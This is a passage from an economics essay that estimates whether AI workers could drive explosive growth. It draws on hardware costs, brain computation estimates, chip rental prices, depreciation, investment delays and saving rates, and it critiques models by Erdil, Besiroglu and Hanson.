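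The cost of an AI worker is proportional to this number, so the same range applies to it. The table shows how growth would depend on that cost. The second column gives the computation that corresponds to each cost on Vera Rubin hardware. The last column uses an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.7. As before, depreciation is zero.

| Cost of an AI worker | Operations a second while working | Saving rate needed for growth of 30% (elasticity 1) | Growth with 20% saving, elasticity 1 | Growth with 20% saving, elasticity 0.7 |
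|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 10^14 | 2% | 286% | 44% |
| $4,000 | 7 × 10^14 | 8% | 76% | 27% |
| $6,000 | 10^15 | 11% | 57% | 24% |
| $15,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 20% | 30% | 17% |
| $37,500 | 6 × 10^15 | 38% | 16% | 11% |
| $60,000 | 10^16 | 53% | 11% | 9% |
| $150,000 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 100% | 6% | 5% |
| $600,000 | 10^17 | impossible | 2% | 2% |

With an elasticity of one and 20% saving, steady growth is explosive if an AI needs no more than 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second to do a person's job. That limit is only 2.5 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, and his range extends to 100 times that guess. With an elasticity of 0.7, the limit falls to about 5 × 10^14, half his best guess. Cheaper hardware has made the case for explosive growth stronger than it was in 2023, but the conclusion is still open to reasonable doubt because estimates of the brain's computation vary so widely.

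Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used. An AI worker would then cost $150,000 at their prices, but $60,000 at 2026 prices. The saving rate required for explosive growth falls from 100% to 53%, which is still more than countries normally save.

It is also unclear how a brain estimate applies to AI. Binder treats it as a loose upper limit on the computation that should be physically necessary, and expects that AI built for a particular task could need less. This is plausible, since a calculator does arithmetic better than a person with a tiny fraction of the computation. But even if 10^15 operations a second are enough to do a job, it may be that nobody knows how to write the software. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need substantially more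 computation than the brain, with the requirement falling later.

I think the main reason not to rely on the $6,000 figure is that it assumes software as efficient as the brain, and AI could do all human work without being that efficient. If the first such systems needed a hundred times as much computation as the best guess for the brain, each AI worker would cost $600,000. They would still be worth building, at least before allowing for depreciation, but growth would stay near its present rate until they became more efficient.

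### What an hour of AI work costs now

We can also look at what existing AI systems cost to run, which requires no comparison with the brain. To compare these costs with the explosion threshold, we need to convert purchase prices into hourly costs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of building an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running one costs $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, including electricity, maintenance, a return to investors and the replacement of old servers. The yearly cost is therefore a little under a fifth of the purchase price. At that ratio, a $15,000 AI worker costs about $2,900 a year, or $1.45 for each of the 2,000 hours an employee would work.

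An American worker costs about $39 an hour in the same data. So for explosive growth at a 20% saving rate, AI must do an hour's worth of human work for less than 4% of that. With an elasticity of 0.7, the limit falls to about 30 cents, or less than 1%. An AI agent that does a job for a tenth of an employee's pay may be cheap enough to adopt, but it is still too expensive for steady explosive growth.

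Renting hardware currently costs 2.5 times as much per hour of work as owning it, by the conversion above. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Matching the central brain estimate takes 1.26 H100s at 40% use without sparsity, so an hour of work costs about $3.70.

Rents are high because hardware is scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that capacity without a long contract was sold out for every type of chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Demand for AI that can do only part of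 human work has already raised the rent of a chip that is several years old. AI that could do all of it would presumably raise demand much more, and rents too, at least until factories caught up.

The cost of running an AI model is measured per token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* measures what it costs the owner of Nvidia's previous generation of hardware to run Kimi, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. In the test, the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. If we apply the measured price to both the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, a model that writes without pause costs the following amounts.

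| Tokens written per second | Cost per million tokens | Cost per hour | Equivalent purchase price of an AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | $0.06 | $0.12 | $1,300 |
| 103 | $0.33 | $1.10 | $11,000 |
| 141 | $0.70 | $3.20 | $33,000 |

The last column assumes that one copy of the model, running for 2,000 hours, does what one employee does in a year. Running the model faster costs much more because each chip then serves fewer copies at once. But even at the slowest speed, the model writes nearly 50 words a second, far faster than anyone can write, so most jobs probably don't need the higher speeds.

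These costs lie on both sides of the explosion threshold, and the middle one is within a factor of two of the $6,000 estimate based on the brain. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods share little besides the price of hardware. It is still weak evidence, since Kimi cannot do most jobs and a model that could do them might be much larger.

### From running costs to finished work

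Growth depends on the cost of finished work. An agent that does an hour of human work in six minutes does it for a tenth of its hourly rate. One that takes as long as a person but succeeds in only one attempt out of five costs five times its hourly rate, and somebody also has to find out which attempt succeeded. At 12 cents an hour, the second agent would cost 60 cents per hour of human work, well below the threshold. At $1.10 an hour, it would cost $5.50, nearly four times the threshold. If an employee on average pay spent even three minutes checking each hour's worth of work, the checking alone would cost $1.95.

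Human checking costs little compared with doing the job by hand, so it is easy to overlook. But in an economy that grows explosively through cheap AI workers, even a few minutes of human attention per hour would be too expensive. AI workers would have to check their own or each other's work.

Agents also consume 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data cited in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. An agent keeps adding to a record of what it has read and done, and this record becomes input to its next step, so the ratio of eight tokens read to one written may be much too low for long jobs.

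New hardware can make this kind of work much cheaper. When Nvidia ran recorded coding sessions on Vera Rubin and its predecessor, the GB300, tokens cost 35 times less on Vera Rubin. Higher raw speed explains only a small part of this drop. By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 rack and costs about one and a half times as much, so a dollar buys about 2.4 times as many operations.

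The manufacturer chose the test, so the 35-fold figure may be close to a best case. Still, the gap suggests that operations per second are a poor measure of how well hardware runs AI agents, which also need to move large amounts of data in and out of memory. This is another weakness of estimates that start from the brain, and it would make AI workers look too expensive.

Better software also makes AI cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. This estimate includes the effects of better software, cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. If prices kept falling at this rate after AI could do all human work, a $150,000 AI worker would cost $15,000 within a year and a half.

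But the same study finds that the cost of running the tests has stayed flat or risen, because developers have used the savings to get higher scores with larger models that reason for longer. The first AI able to do a job is likely to be expensive and use a lot of computation, and it becomes cheap only once people stop needing something better. So the sharp price falls apply to work that AI can already do, and they are weak evidence about what AI would cost when it first becomes able to do the rest.

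All of this evidence comes from writing, programming and answering test questions, tasks where AI is easiest to run and measure and where mistakes are usually easy to correct. Care workers and electricians do physical work and have to get most things right the first time, so we can learn very little from token prices about what it would cost to replace them.

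## Whether hardware prices will keep falling

Erdil and Besiroglu hold the price of an AI worker constant, and Hanson lets it fall on a fixed schedule. The boom doesn't affect the price in either case. But if a society suddenly spent a fifth of its income on AI workers, buyers would bid up the price of chips until factories caught up, which would slow growth. Over a longer period, manufacturers might also learn to make chips more cheaply by making so many of them, which would speed growth up.

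### The pace since 2016

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years. Prices have fallen faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, the price of a given amount of computation falls by a third each year and halves every 1.7 years.

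A longer comparison gives nearly the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold in about nine years.

In Hanson's model, hardware prices must halve about every 3.2 years for growth of 30%. If they halved every 1.7 years, steady growth would be 51%, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range would give 40%.

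However, these figures cover only the chip. The cost of a whole AI worker, as calculated earlier, fell from $15,300 with H100s to $6,000 with Vera Rubin racks. H100s began to sell in large numbers in early 2023, and Vera Rubin had its first big quarter in autumn 2026, with sales of $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). So the full cost has halved about every 2.7 years, which in Hanson's model supports growth of about 35%. A trend based on two points is rough, but it is probably a better guide than the chip price, because the main chips are only 30% of the cost of a Vera Rubin system.

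### Where the gains came from

A dollar buys more computation when engineers design better chips, chips work with shorter numbers, factories fit more transistors onto the same area of silicon, or sellers accept lower margins. Some of these gains can continue longer than others.

The gain from using shorter numbers is the easiest to separate out. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does 400 operations per second on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one that does 100 on 16-bit numbers. The 49% trend therefore leaves out the gain from switching to a shorter format. If 4-bit numbers are good enough for AI workers, switching from 16 bits makes computation another four times cheaper. But developers could repeat this fourfold cut only once more, by going from 4 bits to 1, because no number is shorter than one bit.

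Lower margins could also raise performance per dollar substantially, but only once. At the end of 2025, Google's best-value chip gave the company 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 gave Nvidia's customers, partly because of lower margins. But buyers have not switched to such chips fast enough to explain the trend. Among Nvidia's main chips alone, performance per dollar rose by about 47% a year from the H100 in early 2023 to the GB300 at the end of 2025.

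Epoch AI's data do not separate the effects of design and manufacturing. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses nearly the same manufacturing process for the H100 and its Blackwell successors, including the GB300. So most of the latest jump probably came from design.

Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The price of the H100 itself fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Nearly all the progress came from replacing one design with another, so if research on new designs stopped, the fall in prices would probably slow sharply within a few years.

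### What the shortage of 2026 did to prices

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected rents for H100s to fall a long way once Blackwell chips became plentiful, according to SemiAnalysis. Instead, the rent on a one-year contract rose by almost 40% in five months. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and by spring, buyers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

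Hanson's condition for buying hardware helps explain why such a shortage can make itself worse. People gain by waiting when they expect prices to fall, and by buying early when they expect prices to rise. According to SemiAnalysis, the companies that rent out chips bought early, which tightened supply and raised prices further.

The shortage spread beyond the main chips. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some buyers delayed or abandoned projects. Data-centre space, fibre-optic cable and the gas turbines that power many data centres also became more expensive. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as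 memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. In November, Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year.

Even so, expensive memory has a fairly modest effect on the cost of an AI worker. If the memory and storage in a Vera Rubin rack cost a quarter as much, an AI worker would cost about $5,000 instead of $6,000. In the constant-returns model, that would raise growth before depreciation by about 14%, for example from 57% to 65%.

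Rents for Nvidia chips began to fall in November 2026. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in a month, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SpaceX, which rents out some of its chips, reportedly cut rents on small groups of Blackwell chips by up to about 35%, and Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

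Much of the fall in rents seems to reflect new supply. For most of 2026, nearly all new chips went into contracts of up to five years, mainly with large AI developers and cloud companies, which left few for shorter leases. 凤凰网 reports that an Nvidia programme is now adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and that SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts. About 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented is also vacant because of a new American export rule. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents are still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips.

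The episode suggests that a surge in demand can keep hardware expensive for about a year before new supply starts to bring prices down, though one month of falling rents is weak evidence about the long run. The surge also came from demand for AI that can do only part of human work.

Over the same year, AI itself became much cheaper to use. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper models lower the cost of an AI worker because they need less hardware for the same job, but in a price war the seller still has to pay for the same hardware. Phillips thinks AI companies are increasingly selling below cost, so token prices have probably fallen faster recently than the real cost of producing tokens.

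### How many AI workers the world's chips could run

At $15,000 each, 180 million AI workers, slightly more than the American workforce, would cost $2.7 trillion. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so that total equals nearly fourteen years of spending at the 2025 rate.

Sales have grown quickly since then. Nvidia reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. At that quarterly revenue, Nvidia would take about six years to sell $2.7 trillion of hardware, or less than two and a half years if revenue kept growing by 110% a year. At $6,000 per AI worker, the whole purchase would cost $1.1 trillion, and some of that would pay for buildings and electrical equipment that Nvidia doesn't sell.

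We can also count chips instead of dollars. The table shows the total performance of AI chips sold since 2023, in H100s and in the equivalent number of full-time workers. As before, we assume the chips run day and night at 40% of their top speed without sparsity. For the last row, we also assume that sales in 2026 followed the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in which the computing power sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

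| By the end of | AI chips sold since 2023, in H100s | AI workers, if a job takes 10^14 operations a second | If it takes 10^15 | If it takes 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 46 million | 5 million | 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 6 million | 220 million | 22 million | 2 million |
| 2025 | 22 million | 760 million | 76 million | 8 million |
| 2026 (projected) | 61 million | 2.1 billion | 210 million | 21 million |

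If the central estimate of the brain's computation is right, the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could do the work of more people than are employed in the United States. Those in the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, could do the work of about 5 million people.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware, including ordinary computers, could run at most 100 million simulated workers. That figure doesn't account for AI workers' longer hours. On the same basis, the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could run about 49 million. If sales keep growing at the current rate, AI chips alone will soon be able to run more than 100 million.

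Companies already use most of these chips to train and run existing models, and some are not yet installed. Still, the chips sold in 2026 could run about 137 million AI workers, about half the 267 million that the United States buys in the first year of Erdil and Besiroglu's model. But explosive growth is defined by world output, and the world has about 3.6 billion workers. An extra 137 million would add less than 4% to the workforce and, with a labour exponent of 0.7, less than 3% to output.

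Suppose AI could do every job from the start of 2027, and the computing power sold kept growing at its present rate of 2.5-fold a year. If ordinary capital stayed the same and each AI worker added as much as an average worker, new chips would raise world output by about 6% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 28% in 2029. Growth would pass 30% in the fourth year, so chip supply would delay explosive growth by roughly three years on the central estimate. If a job took 10^16 operations a second, the delay would be two or three years longer.

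### How quickly factories could catch up

That calculation assumes that chip production can keep expanding at its recent pace. Of the 2.5-fold yearly growth, a factor of about 1.5 comes from better performance per dollar and the remaining factor of 1.7 from higher spending. Part of the extra spending has gone to production lines that could also make chips for phones and laptops. SemiAnalysis reports shortages of memory and of capacity on TSMC's N3 process, one of its most advanced, which suggests there is little capacity left to divert from those products. Once that runs out, output can grow only as fast as companies build factories and improve designs.

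A chip factory takes roughly three years to build and equip. TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little under three years. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI, so factories are probably the slower step when both have to expand.

If chip factories have to grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, a company that starts building today has to plan for about five times today's demand. Companies have good reason to hesitate, since a factory that opens after a shortage ends may lose money for years. Long contracts reduce this risk, because a chipmaker or cloud company can borrow against income a customer has already promised. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments have risen to $390 billion, which should give its suppliers some confidence to expand.

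For the first few years of a boom, chip factories would act much like a fixed factor. After that, they would be reproducible like any other factory. AI workers might shorten the wait by helping to build the factories, though nobody has shown that they could do so with such specialised equipment.

### What a change in price does to growth

In the constant-returns model, halving the cost of an AI worker, c, multiplies growth before depreciation by about 1.6, and doubling c divides it by the same number. At a saving rate of 20%, growth would fall from 57% to 35% if c doubled from $6,000, and to 22% if c doubled again. Growth would fall to the explosive threshold if c rose to 2.5 times its original level.

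The effect is smaller when machines cannot easily replace ordinary capital. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the same increase lowers growth from 24% to 17%. Depreciation makes the effect proportionally larger, because expensive AI workers wear out as fast as cheap ones.

Prices could easily rise by more than a factor of 2.5 at first. On the central estimate, one H100 does about 0.8 hours of human work every hour. At American labour costs of $39 an hour, that work is worth $31, while an H100 rents for about $3. If AI could do every job, firms could pay ten times the present rent before people became cheaper. Investors would bid up the purchase price of an AI worker towards the adoption threshold, which is about $230,000 assuming fast depreciation.

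At that price the model gives almost no extra growth, but this result would be misleading because c is the resources it takes to build an AI worker, and a shortage doesn't raise those. A shortage gives chipmakers enormous profits, which they can invest in more factories. During the shortage, factory capacity would limit growth, as in the calculation for 2027 to 2029, and the price would mostly determine who gets the chips. Once factories caught up with demand, competition would bring the price back towards the cost of production, and the steady growth rate would again depend on that cost.

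### Prices that fall with production

The price could also end up lower because of the boom. In a variation on his main model, Hanson drops the fixed schedule and assumes learning by doing, which means that people get better at making things as they make more of them:

A ∝ (all output so far)^φ

c ∝ (all hardware made so far)^(−ψ)

The exponents φ and ψ measure how much people learn. In steady growth, total past production grows at the same rate as yearly production. General technology therefore improves at φ·g, where g is the growth rate of output. Investors add hardware at the rate g + d, where d is the rate at which its price falls. The price then falls at d = ψ·(g + d), or

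d = g · ψ/(1 − ψ)

Putting both rates into the earlier equation for steady growth gives

g = α·n / (1 − κ − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

where n is population growth, κ is the exponent on ordinary capital, α is now the exponent on work that people still do, and γ is the exponent on all hardware, including AI workers. As machines take over jobs, α falls and γ rises by the same amount.

Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, which reproduce the growth of 4.3% a year in his main model before machines take over labour. If α then falls only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.241, world output doubles every 13 months instead of every 16 years. In the version with fixed trends, the same change only shortens the doubling time to 14 years. If α falls to 0.24, which means machines have taken over only 4% of human work, the denominator is no longer positive and steady growth is impossible. Returns are no longer decreasing,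 and growth accelerates without limit.

Growth is so sensitive because cheaper hardware leads people to buy more of it, which lowers its price further. With ψ at 0.89, this loop multiplies the effect of hardware by 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine. Adding 0.01 to the hardware exponent therefore affects returns as much as adding about 0.09 to the exponent on an ordinary input.

Hanson's value of ψ is probably much too high. It implies that price falls by 46% each time total production doubles. In Epoch AI's data, the total computing power of AI chips sold since the start of 2023 doubled about four times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.35-fold. That is a price fall of 19% per doubling, or a ψ of about 0.3. The true value may be somewhat higher, because the data leave out chips sold before 2023. Hanson's estimate is higher because he attributes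 the whole historical fall in prices to experience, but research would explain some of it.

With ψ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about two thirds of human work before decreasing returns disappeared, so Hanson's most dramatic result no longer holds. But growth still accelerates without limit after full automation, because the rest of the economy learns by doing too. Returns to reproducible inputs are 0.77 in his model, and φ adds 0.23, so the total is exactly one even before hardware gets cheaper. If general technology instead improved at an exogenous 1% a year, and only hardware makers learned by doing, the economy would grow steadily at about 9% a year after full automation.

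Learning has a gentler effect in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. If each doubling of production cut the whole cost of an AI worker by 19%, it would raise growth before depreciation by about 16%. A little over three doublings of production would offset a doubling in price. Growth would still keep accelerating, because returns were already constant without learning.

In either model, technology would depend on how much the economy had produced, so it would no longer be exogenous. Learning by doing creates a feedback loop much like the one through research, and φ has the same role in it as the returns to research, r, in the earlier condition r + β > 1. Hanson used fixed trends in his other calculations because he wanted conservative estimates.

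Workers can learn from practice even when new ideas are hard to find, so someone who doubts the research loop might still expect production experience to lower hardware costs. The H100 provides little evidence of this. Its price fell by only 13% while Nvidia sold millions of units, although rising margins could have hidden a larger fall in costs. The big gains came with new designs, which take a great deal of research.

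## Saving, wear and delay

The price of an AI worker determines how much a dollar of investment can earn. Growth also depends on how much people invest, how long the machines last and how soon they start to work. Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation assumes that wear is negligible and investment takes effect instantly. At $15,000 per AI worker and a saving rate of 20%, it gives growth of exactly 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, so even slight wear or a short delay would bring growth below the threshold.

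### What wear costs

At that price, and with the best split between AI workers and other capital, each dollar of the combined stock produces about $1.50 of output a year. Saving 20% of output therefore adds 30% to the stock each year, before subtracting wear. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and other capital loses 5%, the average loss, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, is 22.5%. This reduces growth to about 8%, and restoring 30% growth would require saving about 34% of output.

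In a footnote, Erdil and Besiroglu consider a harsher case in which both kinds of capital lose 30% a year, and say that a saving rate of 40% would still give explosive growth. Their arithmetic is right, but at a saving rate of 20% the economy would not grow.

Assuming a constant percentage loss is pessimistic for computer hardware, though. A chip that runs at full speed for six years and is then scrapped loses no output until the end. In a fast-growing economy most chips are young, so few are scrapped in any given year. Zeoli (2026) calculates in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that if the number of installed AI chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are at most two years old, compared with 33% if the number stays constant.

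The table shows how different rates of loss for chips affect growth when other capital loses 5% a year. The second column gives the working life that would have the same effect, assuming the economy grows at 30% a year and every chip runs at full speed until its owner scraps it.

| AI hardware lost each year | Equivalent working life | Growth at $15,000, 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth at $15,000 | Growth at $6,000, 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth at $6,000 |
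|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 years | 25% | 23% | 52% | 12% |
| 10% | 4.6 years | 22% | 26% | 49% | 13% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 15% | 30% | 42% | 16% |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 8% | 34% | 35% | 18% |
| 40% | 1.9 years | 2% | 39% | 29% | 21% |

At $15,000, growth at 20% saving is below the 30% threshold in every row. At $6,000, the central estimate for 2026 hardware, growth stays above 30% unless chips last only about two years. This result depends on how easily AI workers can do without other capital. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a loss of 30% a year lowers growth at $6,000 from 24% to about 11%.

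### How long AI chips keep working

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, also uses a default loss of 30% a year for computing hardware. The figure comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 chips ran for an average of 2.8 years before failing. Titan operated from 2012 to 2019, and its chips installed in 2017 lasted longer.

Modern chips seem to fail much less often. Zeoli cites records from Delta, an American research cluster, where operators replaced 0.36% of their A100s (the Nvidia chip before the H100) and 0.82% of their H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replaced cards, but cloud companies have also kept older Nvidia chips in service for seven to nine years and retired them while they still worked. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year for H100s comes from counting interruptions to a training run at Meta, including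 memory errors, most of which need only a restart.

Investors have been arguing about much shorter lives for AI chips. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the largest technology companies spread the cost of the chips over five or six years in their accounts, while the investor Michael Burry thinks they are obsolete after two or three. Amazon has cut its estimate of some hardware's useful life from six years to five because technology was improving faster. Meta lengthened its estimate in the same year, as National Law Review reports.

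The case for a short life rests on what old chips can earn. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that hardware reaches the end of its economic life once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital, and that AI hardware reaches this point well before the end of the life assumed in the accounts. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* finds that used chips will sell, but at prices too low to support a life of five or six years. One expert in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expects chips to break down after five to ten years but to be worth running for only three to five. Another thinks they are good for training new models for 18 to 24 months, and for answering users' queries for about five years after that.

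### Why obsolescence is not wear

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that a chip can become obsolete while it is still running, because a new chip does the same work for less. By Zeoli's figures, for example, Amazon rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and it now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Running an A100 costs only about $0.40 an hour, so owners keep using them. Since fewer than 1% of these chips fail each year, nearly all of the fall in price must come from cheaper new computing.

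As in Hanson's model, when the price of machines falls, their owners lose money but the number of working machines stays the same. A calculation that subtracts 30% a year for obsolescence but holds the price of an AI worker constant therefore counts the owners' loss and leaves out buyers' gain from lower prices.

Obsolescence can remove working machines in one case, when a data centre has limited electricity and its owner throws out old chips to make room for new ones. Princeton CITP expects this to happen to H100s. But owners would do it only because the new chips do more work with the same power, so the number of AI workers would still rise.

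A model with constant prices should probably set wear at 5–10% a year, or lower if hardware typically lasts the seven to nine years it does at the cloud companies. At that rate, wear lowers growth by 5 to 9 percentage points instead of 22.

### When investment takes time to arrive

Delay is a separate cost. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu test what happens when saved output takes time to become working capital. Investment that reaches the stock, I, moves gradually towards the amount people save:

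change in K = I

change in I = (s·R·K − I)/T

K is the combined stock of AI workers and other capital, R is the output that a dollar of it produces in a year, and T is the average delay in years. (They write 1/η for T and A for R.) If everything grows at the same rate g, the two equations give

g = (√(1 + 4·T·s·R) − 1) / (2T)

With no delay, the formula reduces to g = s·R, which is 30% when s is 0.2 and R is 1.5. An average delay of two years lowers growth to 21%. The next table applies the formula to other delays, without wear.

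| Average delay | Growth at $15,000, 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth at $15,000 | Growth at $6,000, 20% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 20% | 57% |
| 6 months | 26% | 23% | 46% |
| 1 year | 24% | 26% | 41% |
| 2 years | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| 3 years | 19% | 38% | 30% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the effect of delay "can be safely ignored", partly because they think delays matter only when they are much longer than 18 months. They get the 18 months by setting R to 2/3 a year. But their growth formula gives 1.5 a year at $15,000, so they seem to have used the reciprocal by mistake. With R at 1.5, the 18 months becomes eight. They think the likely delay is a few years, which is much longer than eight months, so by their own test it matters.

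They do recognise that a long delay could cut growth to about 60% of what it would otherwise be. They set this aside because R and s are far more uncertain, which is fair if the question is whether growth could be ten times today's rate or only twice. It is less fair when growth would be exactly at the threshold without a delay, because any delay then takes it below.

Delay also reduces growth more when growth is faster. If each AI worker cost $15,000 and people invested everything they produced, growth would be 150% a year without delay and 65% with a two-year delay. At such speeds, doubling the return or the saving rate multiplies growth by only about 1.5.

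The delay would depend mostly on how long factories take to build. In a sample used by *GATE*, 635 chip plants took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and some recent advanced plants have taken about three. If the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction, as in Binder's calculation, a delay of around a year seems reasonable for chip factories, and a shorter one for equipment that existing factories can make.

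Wear and delay together lower growth more than either does alone. Suppose the saving rate is 20%, AI hardware depreciates by 10% a year, other capital depreciates by 5%, and the average delay is one year. Growth is then 17% if AI workers cost $15,000 and 34% if they cost $6,000. If AI hardware depreciates by 30% a year and the delay is two years, growth falls to 5% at the higher price and 19% at the lower one. So at an ordinary saving rate, growth is no longer explosive at Erdil and Besiroglu's original price, but it is at the central 2026 price unless wear or delay is severe.

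### Whether people would save enough

All these figures are based on a saving rate of 20%. GATE's documentation puts world saving at about 27% of output, so 20% is not a high rate to assume, although much of the 27% replaces worn-out capital or builds houses. With 27% saving and the milder assumptions about wear and delay, growth at a hardware price of $15,000 would be 24% instead of 17%.

People might also save more when investment pays so well. Economists' usual rule for this choice is the one that fitted Binder's figures for consumption:

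growth = (return − impatience)/η

The return is measured after wear, impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. A high return encourages people to postpone consumption, while a high η discourages them because they will be rich later anyway and would rather spend some of the money now.

*GATE* sets impatience at 5% a year and η at 1.45. At a return of 150% a year, the rule gives growth of (1.50 − 0.05)/1.45, or 100% a year, which would require saving about two thirds of output. With the milder wear and a one-year delay, the return falls to 77%, growth to 49% and saving to 58% of output.

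In the version without wear or delay, the saving rate approaches 1/η as the return rises, so people with an η of 5 would never save more than a fifth of output, however high the return. With mild wear and a year's delay, growth at $15,000 reaches 30% only if η is below about 2.4. A meta-analysis cited in GATE's documentation implies an η of about 1.7 for the United States, but studies of financial markets tend to find higher values. The rule therefore favours explosive growth at this price, by a modest margin.

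Trammell and Korinek prove a related result for an economy whose machines keep improving. If η is constant, whatever its value, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Growth stops accelerating only if η rises quickly enough as people get richer, which is one way to describe people running out of things they want.

Both results depend heavily on the rule, which describes a family that plans for ever and is certain to keep what it owns. Economists have estimated η from returns of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether people would respond in the same way to a return of 77%. Saving 58% of output would mean cutting consumption by about half at first. In the model, consumption would return to its old level in about 16 months, but a real economy would take longer to reach its full growth rate, and many people would be unwilling to wait that long.

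Recent spending on AI chips is a small test of how investors respond to high returns. By Zeoli's calculation, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. The first-year figure is a return of 81%, close to the 77% above. Capital spending by the four largest buyers then rose from about $230 billion in 2024 to a planned $670 billion in 2026. So investors respond strongly to returns of this size, but they mostly moved money into one industry, which is much easier than persuading a whole society to consume less.

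### If wages pay for investment

The rule assumes that whoever earns the income from machines can reinvest it. In some overlapping-generations models, automation reduces the saving that funds it. People in these models work and save when young, then live off their savings when old and leave nothing behind. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) use such a model to show how smart machines could lower young people's wages, and with them the saving that pays for the next generation's capital. Gasteiger and Prettner find that automation in this kind of model leads to stagnation even though returns to capital are constant, because wages are the only source of investment.

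With Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, human wages eventually settle at about $22,600 a year if an AI worker costs $15,000. The 180 million workers in the calibration would then earn about $4 trillion a year in total. If investment could come only from wages, it could never exceed that sum, however large the economy became. Growth would stop once replacing worn-out machines took the full $4 trillion a year.

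The assumption that only wages fund investment is much harder to defend when returns are so high. In the simplest of these models, a period lasts about a generation, so savers collect their return once, in old age, and spend it. At 77% a year, someone who invested $1,000 and continuously reinvested the proceeds would have about $47,000 after five years and more than $2 million after ten. Workers who saved even a little would have far more income from capital than from wages long before they retired. Companies also fund investment from their profits.

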